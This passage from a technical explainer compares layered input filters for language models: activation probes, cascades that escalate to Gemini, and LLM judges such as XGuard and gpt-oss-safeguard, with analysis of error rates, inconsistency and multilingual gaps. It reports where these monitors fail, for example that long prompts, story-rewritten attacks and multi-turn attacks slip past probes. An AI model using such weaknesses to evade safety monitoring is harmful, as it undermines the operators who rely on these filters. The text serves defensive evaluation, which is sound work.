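These two percentages probably come from fewer prompts than the 1,718 long attacks the paper lists in its test set. Nearly all the published miss rates on long attacks match a whole number of misses out of 231, and the paper says elsewhere that the researchers removed prompts that overlapped with the training data. If the test set had 231 long attacks, the averaging probe missed 229 and the rolling-window probe missed seven. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of one or two percentage points between the better probes could be.

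Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, as it does with embeddings of separate chunks. One version of the linear probe uses the highest value of a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token. It missed 1.73% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of harmless security conversations.

An attention probe can also be trained directly on long inputs. One trained this way missed 1.34% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.17% of ordinary long prompts. But the activations for such prompts are too large to fit in the processors' memory at once, and training cost 22 times as much. Changing the probe's design achieved a similar result without the extra cost.

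### Probes against prompted Gemini models

The researchers gave the same task to three Gemini models by adding a fixed instruction to each prompt. The table gives false positive rates on ordinary traffic, miss rates on attacks, and the weighted error over all nine kinds of input. "Highest token" is a rolling-window probe that, once trained, uses the highest-scoring single tokens instead of windows. The paper calls this MultiMax.

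| Detector | False positives, short | False positives, long | Misses, short | Misses, several turns | Misses, long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
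| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Rolling window, highest token | 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 22.0% | 1.7% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

The highest-token probe outperforms only one of the language models, Flash-Lite. Its weighted error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. These results contradict the claim in the paper's own text that the probe outperforms all the language models.

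The published errors also match a weight of 2 on each miss rate, not the stated 5. With 5, the error would be about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the highest-token probe and 4.2% for both Pro and the selected probe. Flash would still have the lowest error, but the highest-token probe would move ahead of Pro.

The ranking is quite sensitive to the weights. In an appendix, the researchers report an earlier version of the experiment that gave misses a fifth of their later weight. In that version, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. It achieved this with a stricter threshold, at which it missed 39% of the attacks spread over several turns and 70% of those rewritten as stories. The researchers then increased the weight on misses because these rates were so high.

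The comparison favors the probes in one respect, because the researchers set each probe's threshold to minimize the weighted error on separate data, while the language models only answered yes or no. Eight other instructions for the language models shifted the balance between false positives and misses, but none reduced both. The linear probes, however, may have been at a disadvantage. In a side experiment on public data, the researchers' linear probe had a median ROC-AUC of 0.81, against 0.94 for a similar probe from earlier work. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Better settings might therefore reduce the linear probe's errors on short inputs, but averaging over a long input could still hide a short passage.

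Probes and language models fail on different inputs, which the overall error does not show. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. The probe also flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives, compared with 14.1% for Flash. But it missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 20.7% for Flash. It also missed nearly twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did, which may be partly because the training data contained only 41 examples of them.

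Chance also affects a probe's accuracy, because training starts from random weights. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on the data used for setting thresholds. This usually helped much less than choosing a better design. They also searched about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best had an error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the selected probe's 2.64%. The search used some long inputs to compare designs, so its result is weaker evidence of how a probe would handle input lengths its developers never considered.

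A probe may work better on unfamiliar inputs if the protected model is first prompted to classify them. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a method that follows the user's message with a short instruction to classify it and takes the activations from that point. The model processes only a few extra tokens, and it does so on a temporary copy of its state, so the instruction doesn't affect the reply. Earlier work by Tillman and Mossing found that such instructions help when inputs differ from the training data.

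### Sending uncertain inputs to Gemini

The probe and the language models fail on different inputs, so combining them can work better than using either alone. The DeepMind cascade, like GuardChain, escalates prompts that score between two thresholds, but its thresholds don't have to be equally far from 0.5. Escalated prompts go to a Gemini model, whose verdict is final.

To find good pairs of thresholds, the researchers ranked the prompts by probe score and began with a cascade that sends every prompt to Gemini. They then let the probe decide more and more prompts from the two ends of the ranking, each time choosing the end that added less error per Gemini call avoided. The error falls at first because the probe is right about some prompts that Gemini gets wrong, then rises as the probe starts to decide prompts it can't classify reliably.

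At the best setting, the cascade escalated about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. The improvement depends on which prompts it escalates. Escalating a random 8% would give an expected error of 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or 2.59%, hardly better than the probe's. Flash was also a better second layer than Pro at every level of cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

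They report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That figure doesn't fit an escalation rate of 8%. If all prompts cost the same, escalating 8% of them would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. The escalated prompts may have been shorter than average, or the reported cost may come from a setting that escalates fewer prompts. An appendix adds to the uncertainty by giving the rate at the best setting as about 3%. On any of these figures, the cascade is far cheaper than Flash alone.

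The evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weaker. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and most settings' intervals overlap. The researchers also varied the thresholds on the test data. They argue that this matters little because they adjusted only one quantity, but the lowest error found this way still likely understates the true error somewhat. The safer conclusion is that the cascade roughly matches Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products, but the paper gives no error rates from that use.

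### Adding terms only when the score is uncertain

A cascade can also consist entirely of calculations on activations. Oldfield and colleagues extend the linear probe with terms that multiply activation values together. In a linear probe, the weight on each value doesn't depend on the other values. The added terms let two values count as evidence of harm only when both are high, much as LightGBM can learn that "ignore" matters mainly next to "instructions".

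For Gemma 3 27B, a separate weight for each ordered pair of its 5,376 values would mean almost 29 million weights, and triples would be far worse. The researchers therefore use a compressed form:

s = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

Here z is the average activation vector over all tokens, k runs from 2 to 5, and r runs from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction, and λₖᵣ is its weight. Raising uₖᵣ · z to the power k produces all the products of k entries of z at once. The whole probe has about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

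The researchers train the linear part first and freeze it, then train the squared terms, and so on. The probe can therefore stop after any power and still give a usable score. It continues only while the probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the linear part gives a score s of 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57. This is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the probe adds the squared terms. If they contribute −2, s becomes −1.7 and the probability falls to 0.15, so the probe stops and classifies the input as acceptable.

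On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with many jailbreaks, the full polynomial had a higher F1 than the linear probe for all four models tested, though only by 0.0004 to 0.0135. For some types of harm, such as requests for private information about a person, accuracy rose by almost ten percentage points. Stopping early gave about the same F1 as always computing every term, and on average took only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

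That saving matters little, because computing every term of the polynomial for every message adds little work for a provider. The probe computes the polynomial once per message, and its 1.4 million parameters require less computation than a separate 4B model uses on one token. The polynomial also takes an average over all tokens as its input, so it would probably miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt, as the linear probe does.

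In the same study, the linear probe on Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 0.869 on WildGuardMix, about the same as GPT-4o mini (0.866) and higher than Llama Guard 3 (0.769), a guard model with eight billion parameters. But only the probe was trained on WildGuardMix labels, so its advantage could come from fitting that dataset's definition of harm.

On ToxicChat, another collection, made up of real conversations with a chatbot, the linear probe flagged 12.5% of the acceptable prompts and the polynomial flagged 8.0%. On a collection from OpenAI, both flagged about a third of the acceptable texts. Many of these errors come from differences in policy. For example, the polynomial flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat counts as acceptable. A probe learns the standard behind its training labels, so an operator with a different policy has to label new examples and retrain it.

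## What does an LLM judge add, and what mistakes does it make?

Unlike a probe or a small classifier, an LLM judge can take the written policy as input. It can apply the policy's exceptions, consider the user's stated purpose, and follow a rule change as soon as the operator edits the policy. But judges flag many acceptable requests that look harmful, and a verdict can change when the operator rewords the policy or runs the same input again.

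### Three kinds of judge

A general-purpose language model with a policy in its prompt is the easiest judge to set up and needs no training examples. Google DeepMind used Gemini models this way for comparison with its probes, and the Singapore tests used GPT-4o mini.

Guard models, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, are language models fine-tuned to detect a fixed set of harms. They learn what each category covers during training, so adding a policy to the prompt may have little effect. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard accepts a policy as context but continues to use its own categories. If a bank added a rule against discussing competitors' loans, such a model might still check only for harms like violence and hate speech.

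A policy-following model applies whatever policy the operator supplies with the input. OpenAI released two in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, both of which generate intermediate reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with conventional classifiers, which never receive the policy and have to learn it indirectly from examples people labeled under it.

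Some models belong to both groups. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *YuFeng-XGuard*, describe a guard model from Alibaba with 28 built-in harm categories. Its 8-billion-parameter version also lets an operator add or redefine categories in the prompt. XGuard's first output token is a category, and the probability of that token serves as its confidence. The model can then generate an explanation, or the software can stop it there to save time. XGuard classifies an input as unsafe if

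s(c) ≥ τ(c)

where c is the predicted harm category, s(c) is the confidence and τ(c) is the threshold for that category. An operator can therefore set a stricter threshold for weapons than for financial advice.

### A question about an allergy medicine

Suppose a teenager asks a homework app, "Where can I buy Benadryl?" Benadryl is a common allergy medicine, but a viral challenge involves taking dangerous amounts of it. The app's operator uses a policy on dangerous activities from OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. In shortened form, the relevant categories are:

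| Label | Content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DC0 | Safety advice, education, or news without details that a reader could copy | VALID |
| DC1 | Praise or encouragement of a dangerous activity | INVALID |
| DC2 | Instructions, preparation or materials for a dangerous activity | INVALID |

The policy also forbids linking to materials for a challenge "when user intent is present". A judge that applies it correctly would handle the question roughly as follows.

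1. The software puts the policy in the system message and the teenager's question in the user message.
2. The judge compares the question with the categories. The challenge requires Benadryl, so asking where to buy it could fall under DC2.
3. The judge checks for intent. The question mentions neither the challenge nor a plan to take too much.
4. The judge outputs DC0 and VALID, and the app answers the question.

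If the teenager had asked, "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?", the label would be DC2 and the verdict INVALID. The policy lists both questions as examples with these labels, so they show the intended behavior and don't test the model.

A keyword rule for "Benadryl" would treat the two questions alike, and their embeddings would probably be very similar. A small classifier could learn the difference if it had enough examples of this kind. The judge gets the distinction from the policy. But it has to rely on what the user writes, so a teenager who doesn't mention the challenge gets the same verdict as one with hay fever.

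Earlier messages can also determine whether a message is dangerous. The policy gives "How do I last longer?" as an example of DC2. On its own, the question could be about running, and it is dangerous only if the conversation is about something like a choking challenge. A judge can read the whole conversation, whereas a layer that checks only the newest message lacks that context.

If the operator later decides that the app should never say where to buy medicines, one new line in the policy can change the verdict on the next message. OpenAI uses an internal judge called Safety Reasoner this way, often launching a new model with strict policies and adjusting them as the company learns which risks actually occur. The same method works for off-purpose inputs, since the policy can describe an application's task instead of listing harms.

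### Scores on standard tests

Lin and colleagues compared XGuard with other guards on ten collections of prompts. The table shows F1 scores for eight of the models. OR-Bench tests for over-refusal, mostly with acceptable prompts that look harmful. The last column, which is not in the paper, averages the scores excluding OR-Bench and S-Eval.

| Judge | OR-Bench | S-Eval | ToxicChat | All ten | Other eight |
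|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard 8B | 41.9 | 92.5 | 71.1 | 82.8 | 86.7 |
| XGuard 0.6B | 41.8 | 91.7 | 74.4 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 10.3 | 86.3 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 21.5 | 72.7 | 81.3 | 78.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 10.0 | 86.6 | 63.7 | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 5.8 | 85.4 | 71.0 | 77.2 | 85.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 9.2 | 79.8 | 64.1 | 76.6 | 84.7 |
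| Llama Guard 3 8B | 36.7 | 68.0 | 48.4 | 73.6 | 78.9 |

XGuard's lead comes entirely from two tests, S-Eval and OR-Bench. S-Eval supplied XGuard's harm categories and much of its training data, so a high score there is unsurprising. Without those two tests, PolyGuard is slightly ahead and seven of the eight models are within 2.5 points of each other. Size also matters little here, since the 0.6-billion-parameter version of XGuard, which Alibaba trained to imitate the larger one, scores almost the same.

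The results for gpt-oss-safeguard depend on the policy it receives. Lin and colleagues gave it the standards they had used to label XGuard's training data, and it scored 71.0 on ToxicChat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 79.9 for the same model on ToxicChat, with a short prompt based on OpenAI's policies. Other settings may have differed too, but a model that follows its policy faithfully will score lower when that policy doesn't match the test's labels.

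OpenAI also ran a harder internal test with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right.

| Model | All policies correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without safeguard training | 32.5% |

These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. With five policies and independent errors, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy. The 20b model slightly outperforms gpt-5-thinking, a general model from 2025, which suggests that training for the task can make up for a smaller size. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy-following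 model is most useful where those examples don't exist yet.

### Rules that are new to the judge

A better test of a policy-following model uses rules that were not in its training data. Lin and colleagues built two such tests. One adds new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on certain goods, and the other widens or narrows existing harm categories.

| Judge | Recall, new rules | Precision, new rules | Recall, changed categories | Precision, changed categories |
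|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 92% | 95% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| XGuard 8B | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |

Letting Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, reason before answering raised its recall on new rules from 32% to 86%. XGuard did nearly as well without reasoning, probably because its training included similar cases. Lin and colleagues had another model write rules that reversed a text's label, for example by banning something harmless. The text alone then no longer predicted the answer, so XGuard had to use the rule. Alibaba designed both the training data and the tests, so the comparison favors XGuard.

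All the models had low precision when a category's definition changed. If half of the test cases violated the revised rule, XGuard's scores imply that it flagged about 48% of the acceptable cases. A likely cause is that the models keep applying the old definition after the operator narrows it, though the published scores don't separate narrowed categories from widened ones. An operator who adds an exception to reduce false alarms should therefore check that the exception works.

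Training on ordinary safety data doesn't seem to teach a model to apply user-written policies. In *DynaGuard* (2025), such training apparently raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B from 41.0 to 79.6 on standard safety tests, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on a test of user-written policies. To get the benefit of reasoning with less delay, *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses the reasoning into ten internal vectors, which the model processes instead of writing out its steps. The 4B version averaged 84.5% accuracy and 77.9% F1 on tests with policies supplied at run time.

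### GLiNER Guard in front of XGuard

*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) puts an encoder of 147 million parameters in front of XGuard 8B. The encoder takes the input and a list of labels together and scores all the labels at once, without generating text. When its confidence is below a threshold, the cascade sends the input to XGuard.

They tested the pair on PolyGuard, a multilingual collection of prompts and replies that shares its name with the PolyGuard model. They plot results at five thresholds (0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99) and give exact figures for the two highest.

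| Setup | Prompts sent to XGuard | F1, prompts | Replies sent to XGuard | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Raising the threshold steadily improves F1 and increases the number of calls to XGuard. At 0.95, the cascade escalates 43% of prompts and closes 57% of the gap between the two models. Escalating a random 43% would close very roughly 43% of the gap, so the encoder's confidence is only moderately useful for finding its errors. Even at 0.99, the cascade scores 4.7 points below XGuard on prompts, so the encoder makes some errors with at least 99% confidence. In DeepMind's tests, escalating about 8% of prompts matched the larger model. The two escalation rates aren't directly comparable, because PolyGuard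 contains far more harmful and difficult inputs than ordinary traffic does.

Minko and colleagues expect the judge to help most with multilingual inputs, long outputs and difficult replies, and their scores for the separate models partly support this. XGuard leads the encoder by only 1.5 points on StrongReject, a collection of plainly harmful requests, and by 6.2 on prompts from Aegis 2.0, a safety test. On PolyGuard, it leads by about 20 points for prompts and 30 for replies. An operator might therefore escalate by language or length as well as by confidence, particularly since the encoder was trained on at most 384 tokens per input.

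The paper also compares seven larger guards, but its scores for them match those of Lin and colleagues to the decimal. These scores were probably copied, so they don't independently confirm the Alibaba results.

### Acceptable requests that look harmful

The low scores on OR-Bench show that judges, like classifiers, have trouble with hard negatives. If gpt-oss-safeguard caught every harmful prompt in the collection, its F1 of 5.8 would mean a precision of 3%, or about 32 false alarms for each correct flag. On the same assumption, XGuard's F1 of 41.9 would mean about three. OR-Bench concentrates difficult cases, so these ratios would be much better on everyday messages. But in a cascade, the judge receives mostly inputs that earlier layers flagged, and many of those are hard negatives.

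A judge can also score well on OR-Bench by flagging fewer inputs overall. Llama Guard 3 has the third-highest OR-Bench score in the table, but the lowest scores on S-Eval and ToxicChat. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which the operator can count as safe (loose mode) or unsafe (strict mode). For the 8B version, switching from strict to loose mode raises F1 on ToxicChat from 63.7 to 81.3 but lowers it on S-Eval from 86.6 to 72.7. A cascade could instead send "Controversial" inputs to another layer or a human reviewer.

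Lin and colleagues trained XGuard to accept constructive answers to sensitive questions. They had language models rewrite evasive replies to be helpful and harmless, then added the results to the training data. XGuard has the highest F1 on S-Eval 2.0, which tests whether guards allow such content, with 93.7 on prompts against 83.6 for gpt-oss-safeguard. As with the original S-Eval, the test is closely related to the training data, so the lead is less impressive. Lin and colleagues did not measure how much the rewritten replies contributed.

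### Different verdicts on the same input

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a judge can give different verdicts on the same input. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from rounding differences and the way servers process several requests together.

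A larger model can be a less consistent judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10% of its verdicts on repeated runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24%. Both studies tested general judging tasks, not safety filtering, so a judge may be more consistent on plainly harmful or harmless inputs.

Taking a majority vote reduces the randomness but requires extra runs. If a judge gives its less common verdict on an input 10% of the time, the majority of three independent runs gives that verdict 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the judge is evenly split on an input or makes the same error every time. A guard like XGuard avoids most of the randomness by comparing a probability with a threshold instead of picking a token at random.

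Small changes to a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet judge that became more or less strict depending on whether its prompt called it a "senior AI safety evaluator" or a "seasoned content safety specialist". This judge graded replies, but the same could happen with one that screens inputs.

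*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether LLM judges change their verdicts on records of AI agents' actions when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. On clear cases, rewording raised the rate of changed verdicts by 2.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku and 3.7 for DeepSeek. In one example, an agent had refused a plainly illegal request. The judge called the record unsafe in every run, then called it safe when an irrelevant exception was moved to the start of the policy. The unsafe verdict seems to have been wrong, since the agent had refused, so consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate.

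For Gemini, the increase was 6.5 points among verdicts that the software could read, but 21.5 points if unreadable outputs count as changes. An operator therefore has to decide what happens when a judge doesn't return a valid verdict. OpenAI recommends specifying the exact output format near the start of the policy and repeating it before the examples.

A judge also processes untrusted text, which can influence its verdict.

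### Uneven results across languages

Lin and colleagues' tests include two multilingual prompt collections, PolyGuard and RTP-LX, the latter of which contains toxic text. The table compares F1 scores in English and Arabic.

| Judge | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, Arabic | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 88.8 | 52.8 | 88.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 86.7 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 42.7 |
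| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 89.8 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.2 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 78.3 |
| XGuard 8B | 88.2 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 84.1 |

WildGuard is one of the best judges in English but nearly useless on toxic Arabic prompts. Qwen3Guard also does much worse on these prompts in loose mode, but for a different reason. The drop disappears in strict mode, which counts "Controversial" prompts as unsafe, so the model apparently labels most of the toxic Arabic prompts "Controversial" instead of "Unsafe". A threshold chosen on English inputs can therefore fail in another language even when the model can detect the harm.

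To train XGuard, Lin and colleagues translated a safety collection into 25 languages and discarded translations that no longer matched their labels. XGuard's scores vary much less between languages than WildGuard's, though the paper doesn't isolate the effect of the translations. They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct verdicts and categories. This training raised F1 on multilingual prompts from 74.2 to 79.3 when the model explained its reasoning before the verdict, but by only 0.2 points when it gave the verdict first. Alibaba left reinforcement learning out of the released model, which gives its verdict first to save time.

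### Vague rules and poor explanations

A policy that seems clear to its author may not settle a particular case. In one of the Alibaba examples, an online shop bans "wildlife and hunting tools", and a user asks for selling points for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. XGuard flagged the request with a confidence of 0.67. Its explanation relied on wildlife protection laws, which the shop's rule doesn't mention. The usual threshold of 0.5 would block this request and a threshold of 0.7 would allow it, but the operator still has to decide whether a mousetrap is a hunting tool and add that decision to the policy.

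Even sample policies can have gaps. A spam policy in OpenAI's guide uses severity levels 0, 2, 3 and 4 but requires the judge to lower the level by one in unclear cases, so an unclear case at level 2 would go to level 1, which doesn't exist. The guide advises operators to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule wins in a conflict, and to include examples from both sides of the boundary. Based on early testing, it recommends policies of about 400 to 600 tokens, although the judge can handle about 10,000.

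Adding more policies to one prompt slightly reduces accuracy, according to the same guide. *Jev-Guard* (2026) addresses this by having the model select the relevant policy from a tree, then classify the input under it. The paper reports that the model chose the right branch 93.10% of the time and that its safety verdicts were 93.72% accurate on 7,033 cases. The system checks the actions of AI agents, so its accuracy on chat messages could differ.

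Explanations help an operator find such problems, but they don't reliably show how the judge reached its verdict. Another Alibaba example uses a rule against suggestive descriptions that apply more than three adjectives to a body part. XGuard flagged a sentence with a confidence of 0.90. Its explanation gave a count of four adjectives for a collarbone but listed five, three of which described fingers. XGuard generates its explanation after the verdict, so the faulty count can't have caused the decision. Reasoning generated before a verdict can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may refer to rules that aren't in the operator's policy.

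One remedy is to train only on explanations that support the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a method where a larger model writes an explanation for each labeled example, and a filter removes explanations that don't apply the policy or don't justify the verdict. Reinforcement learning also helped in the Alibaba tests. Before that training, asking XGuard to explain before giving its verdict lowered F1 on all eight groups of tests. Afterward, explaining first raised F1 on six of the eight.

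## How do errors combine when layers are chained?

The error rates of a cascade depend on which layers can block an input. If every layer can block, each added layer reduces misses but increases false alarms. The reverse is true if only the last layer can block. The size of both effects depends on how often the layers make mistakes on the same inputs.

### When only the last layer may block

In this arrangement, each earlier layer either allows an input or escalates it, as in the Anthropic system described earlier. The cascade blocks an input only if every layer flags it. If rᵢ is the recall of layer i and fᵢ is its false positive rate, then for n layers

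recall = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

For each layer after the first, the rates apply only to the inputs that reach it. For example, r₂ is the second layer's recall on the harmful inputs that the first layer escalated. This may differ a lot from the same detector's recall on a general test set.

Multiplication shrinks small numbers much faster than numbers close to 1. Ten layers, each with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 30%, have a combined recall of 90% and a combined false positive rate of about six in a million. This is how the 2001 face detector could reject almost every window without a face using a series of fairly crude tests. But every layer needs very high recall. With 90% recall per layer, ten layers would catch only 35% of harmful inputs.

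### When any layer may block

Here each layer blocks what it flags and sends everything else to the next layer. The cascade misses an unacceptable input only if every layer misses it, and allows an acceptable one only if no layer flags it:

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Suppose five layers each have a false positive rate of 2% and their errors are independent. Together they flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of acceptable inputs. If each layer catches 60% of harmful inputs, together they catch 99%.

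The table shows how both arrangements perform on a million messages, 100 of them harmful. Each layer has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and the layers' errors are independent of each other.

| Arrangement | Harmful messages blocked | Acceptable messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% |
| Two layers, only the last may block | 81 | 400 | 16.8% |
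| Two layers, either may block | 99 | 39,596 | 0.25% |

If either layer can block a message, the system stops 18 more harmful messages than if only the last layer can, but it also refuses about 39,000 more acceptable ones.

### Two thresholds per layer

Many cascades combine the two arrangements by giving each early layer two thresholds, as GuardChain does. The layer allows inputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one and escalates the rest.

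Suppose that, of the harmful inputs reaching layer i, the layer blocks a share bᵢ, escalates a share eᵢ and allows the rest. For three layers,

recall = b₁ + e₁b₂ + e₁e₂b₃

If the first of two layers blocks 50% of harmful inputs and escalates 40% to the second, which blocks 90% of those it receives, recall is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 86%. The same formula gives the false positive rate when the percentages refer to acceptable inputs.

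Moving one threshold to an extreme turns this rule into one of the simpler arrangements. The layer never blocks if the upper threshold is above every possible score, and it never allows an input without a further check if the lower threshold is below every possible score.

### A second layer for the million messages

The single-layer filter in the opening example flagged 95 of 100 harmful messages and 9,999 acceptable ones. Suppose it escalates these 10,094 messages to a second layer, which has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% on them.

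| | First layer alone | Both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 95 | 85.5 on average |
| Acceptable messages flagged | 9,999 | about 200 |
| Recall | 95% | 85.5% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.02% |
| Precision | 0.94% | 30% |

On all million messages, the second layer alone would have a precision of only 0.45%, assuming the same rates. Neither detector reaches 1% alone, but together they reach 30%. The odds that a flagged message is harmful show why:

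odds = π / (1 − π) × r₁/f₁ × r₂/f₂

Here π is again the share of all messages that are harmful. The odds that a message is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from the first layer multiplies them by 0.95/0.01, or 95, and a flag from the second multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, or 45. The final odds are about 0.43, a probability of 30%.

However, the cascade lowers recall. It misses 14.5 harmful messages on average: the first layer allows 5 and the second allows 9.5. Lowering the first layer's threshold recovers some of them. If the first layer had a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the second layer's rates stayed the same, the cascade would catch 89.1 harmful messages. It would also flag about 2,000 acceptable ones, and precision would fall to 4.3%.

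In practice, the second layer's rates would probably change too. The roughly 90,000 extra acceptable messages got lower scores from the first layer, so many of them should be easy for the second layer to clear. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, they would add 90 false alarms instead of 1,800, and precision would be about 24%. A team therefore can't use the second layer's old error rates to predict the effect of changing the first layer's threshold.

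### When layers make the same mistakes

Multiplying two detectors' overall error rates is valid only if their errors are independent. The table shows how much the combined rates can change when the errors are not independent. It assumes that, across all traffic, one layer has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the other has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| Overlap between the layers' flags | Recall, only the last may block | False positives, only the last may block | Recall, either may block | False positives, either may block |
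|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 85% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Independent | 85.5% | 0.02% | 99.5% | 2.98% |
| As much as possible | 90% | 1% | 95% | 2% |

When the layers' errors overlap, the extra layer provides less of its intended benefit. If only the last layer may block, overlap slightly improves recall but can raise false alarms from about 200 to 9,999. If either layer may block, overlap slightly reduces false alarms but can raise misses from 0.5% to 5% of harmful inputs.

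Even a weak correlation matters. If ρ is the correlation between the two layers' flags on acceptable inputs, the share that both layers flag is

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂))

With ρ = 0.1, the cascade would flag 0.16% of acceptable messages instead of 0.02%, or about 1,600 messages instead of 200. Precision would fall from 30% to about 5%.

These correlations are likely because the same inputs are hard for many detectors. A question about treating an overdose contains a phrase from a keyword list, resembles stored harmful examples, and shares vocabulary with a classifier's harmful training data. Most messages in ordinary traffic are easy to classify, so a layer's false positive rate on that traffic is a poor estimate of its rate on the inputs an earlier layer escalates. The team has to measure that rate on escalated inputs.

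GuardChain's SVM and Mamba classifiers each misclassified about 4% of the prompts on familiar data. Majhi and colleagues report that 23% of their errors overlap, and conclude that the two classifiers fail on disjoint inputs. But if the errors were independent, both classifiers would be wrong on only about 2% of the prompts that at least one got wrong, so the overlap is roughly ten times what chance would produce. The two classifiers do complement each other, but less than they would if their errors were independent.

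### What happened when GuardChain's layers were combined

GuardChain runs pattern rules first, then LightGBM, then Mamba on a GPU (graphics processing unit). The table compares the full pipeline with its parts on the three tests described earlier. Delay is the average time per prompt when prompts are processed one at a time.

| Setup | F1, familiar | Delay | F1, held-out | Delay | F1, corrupted | Delay |
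|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
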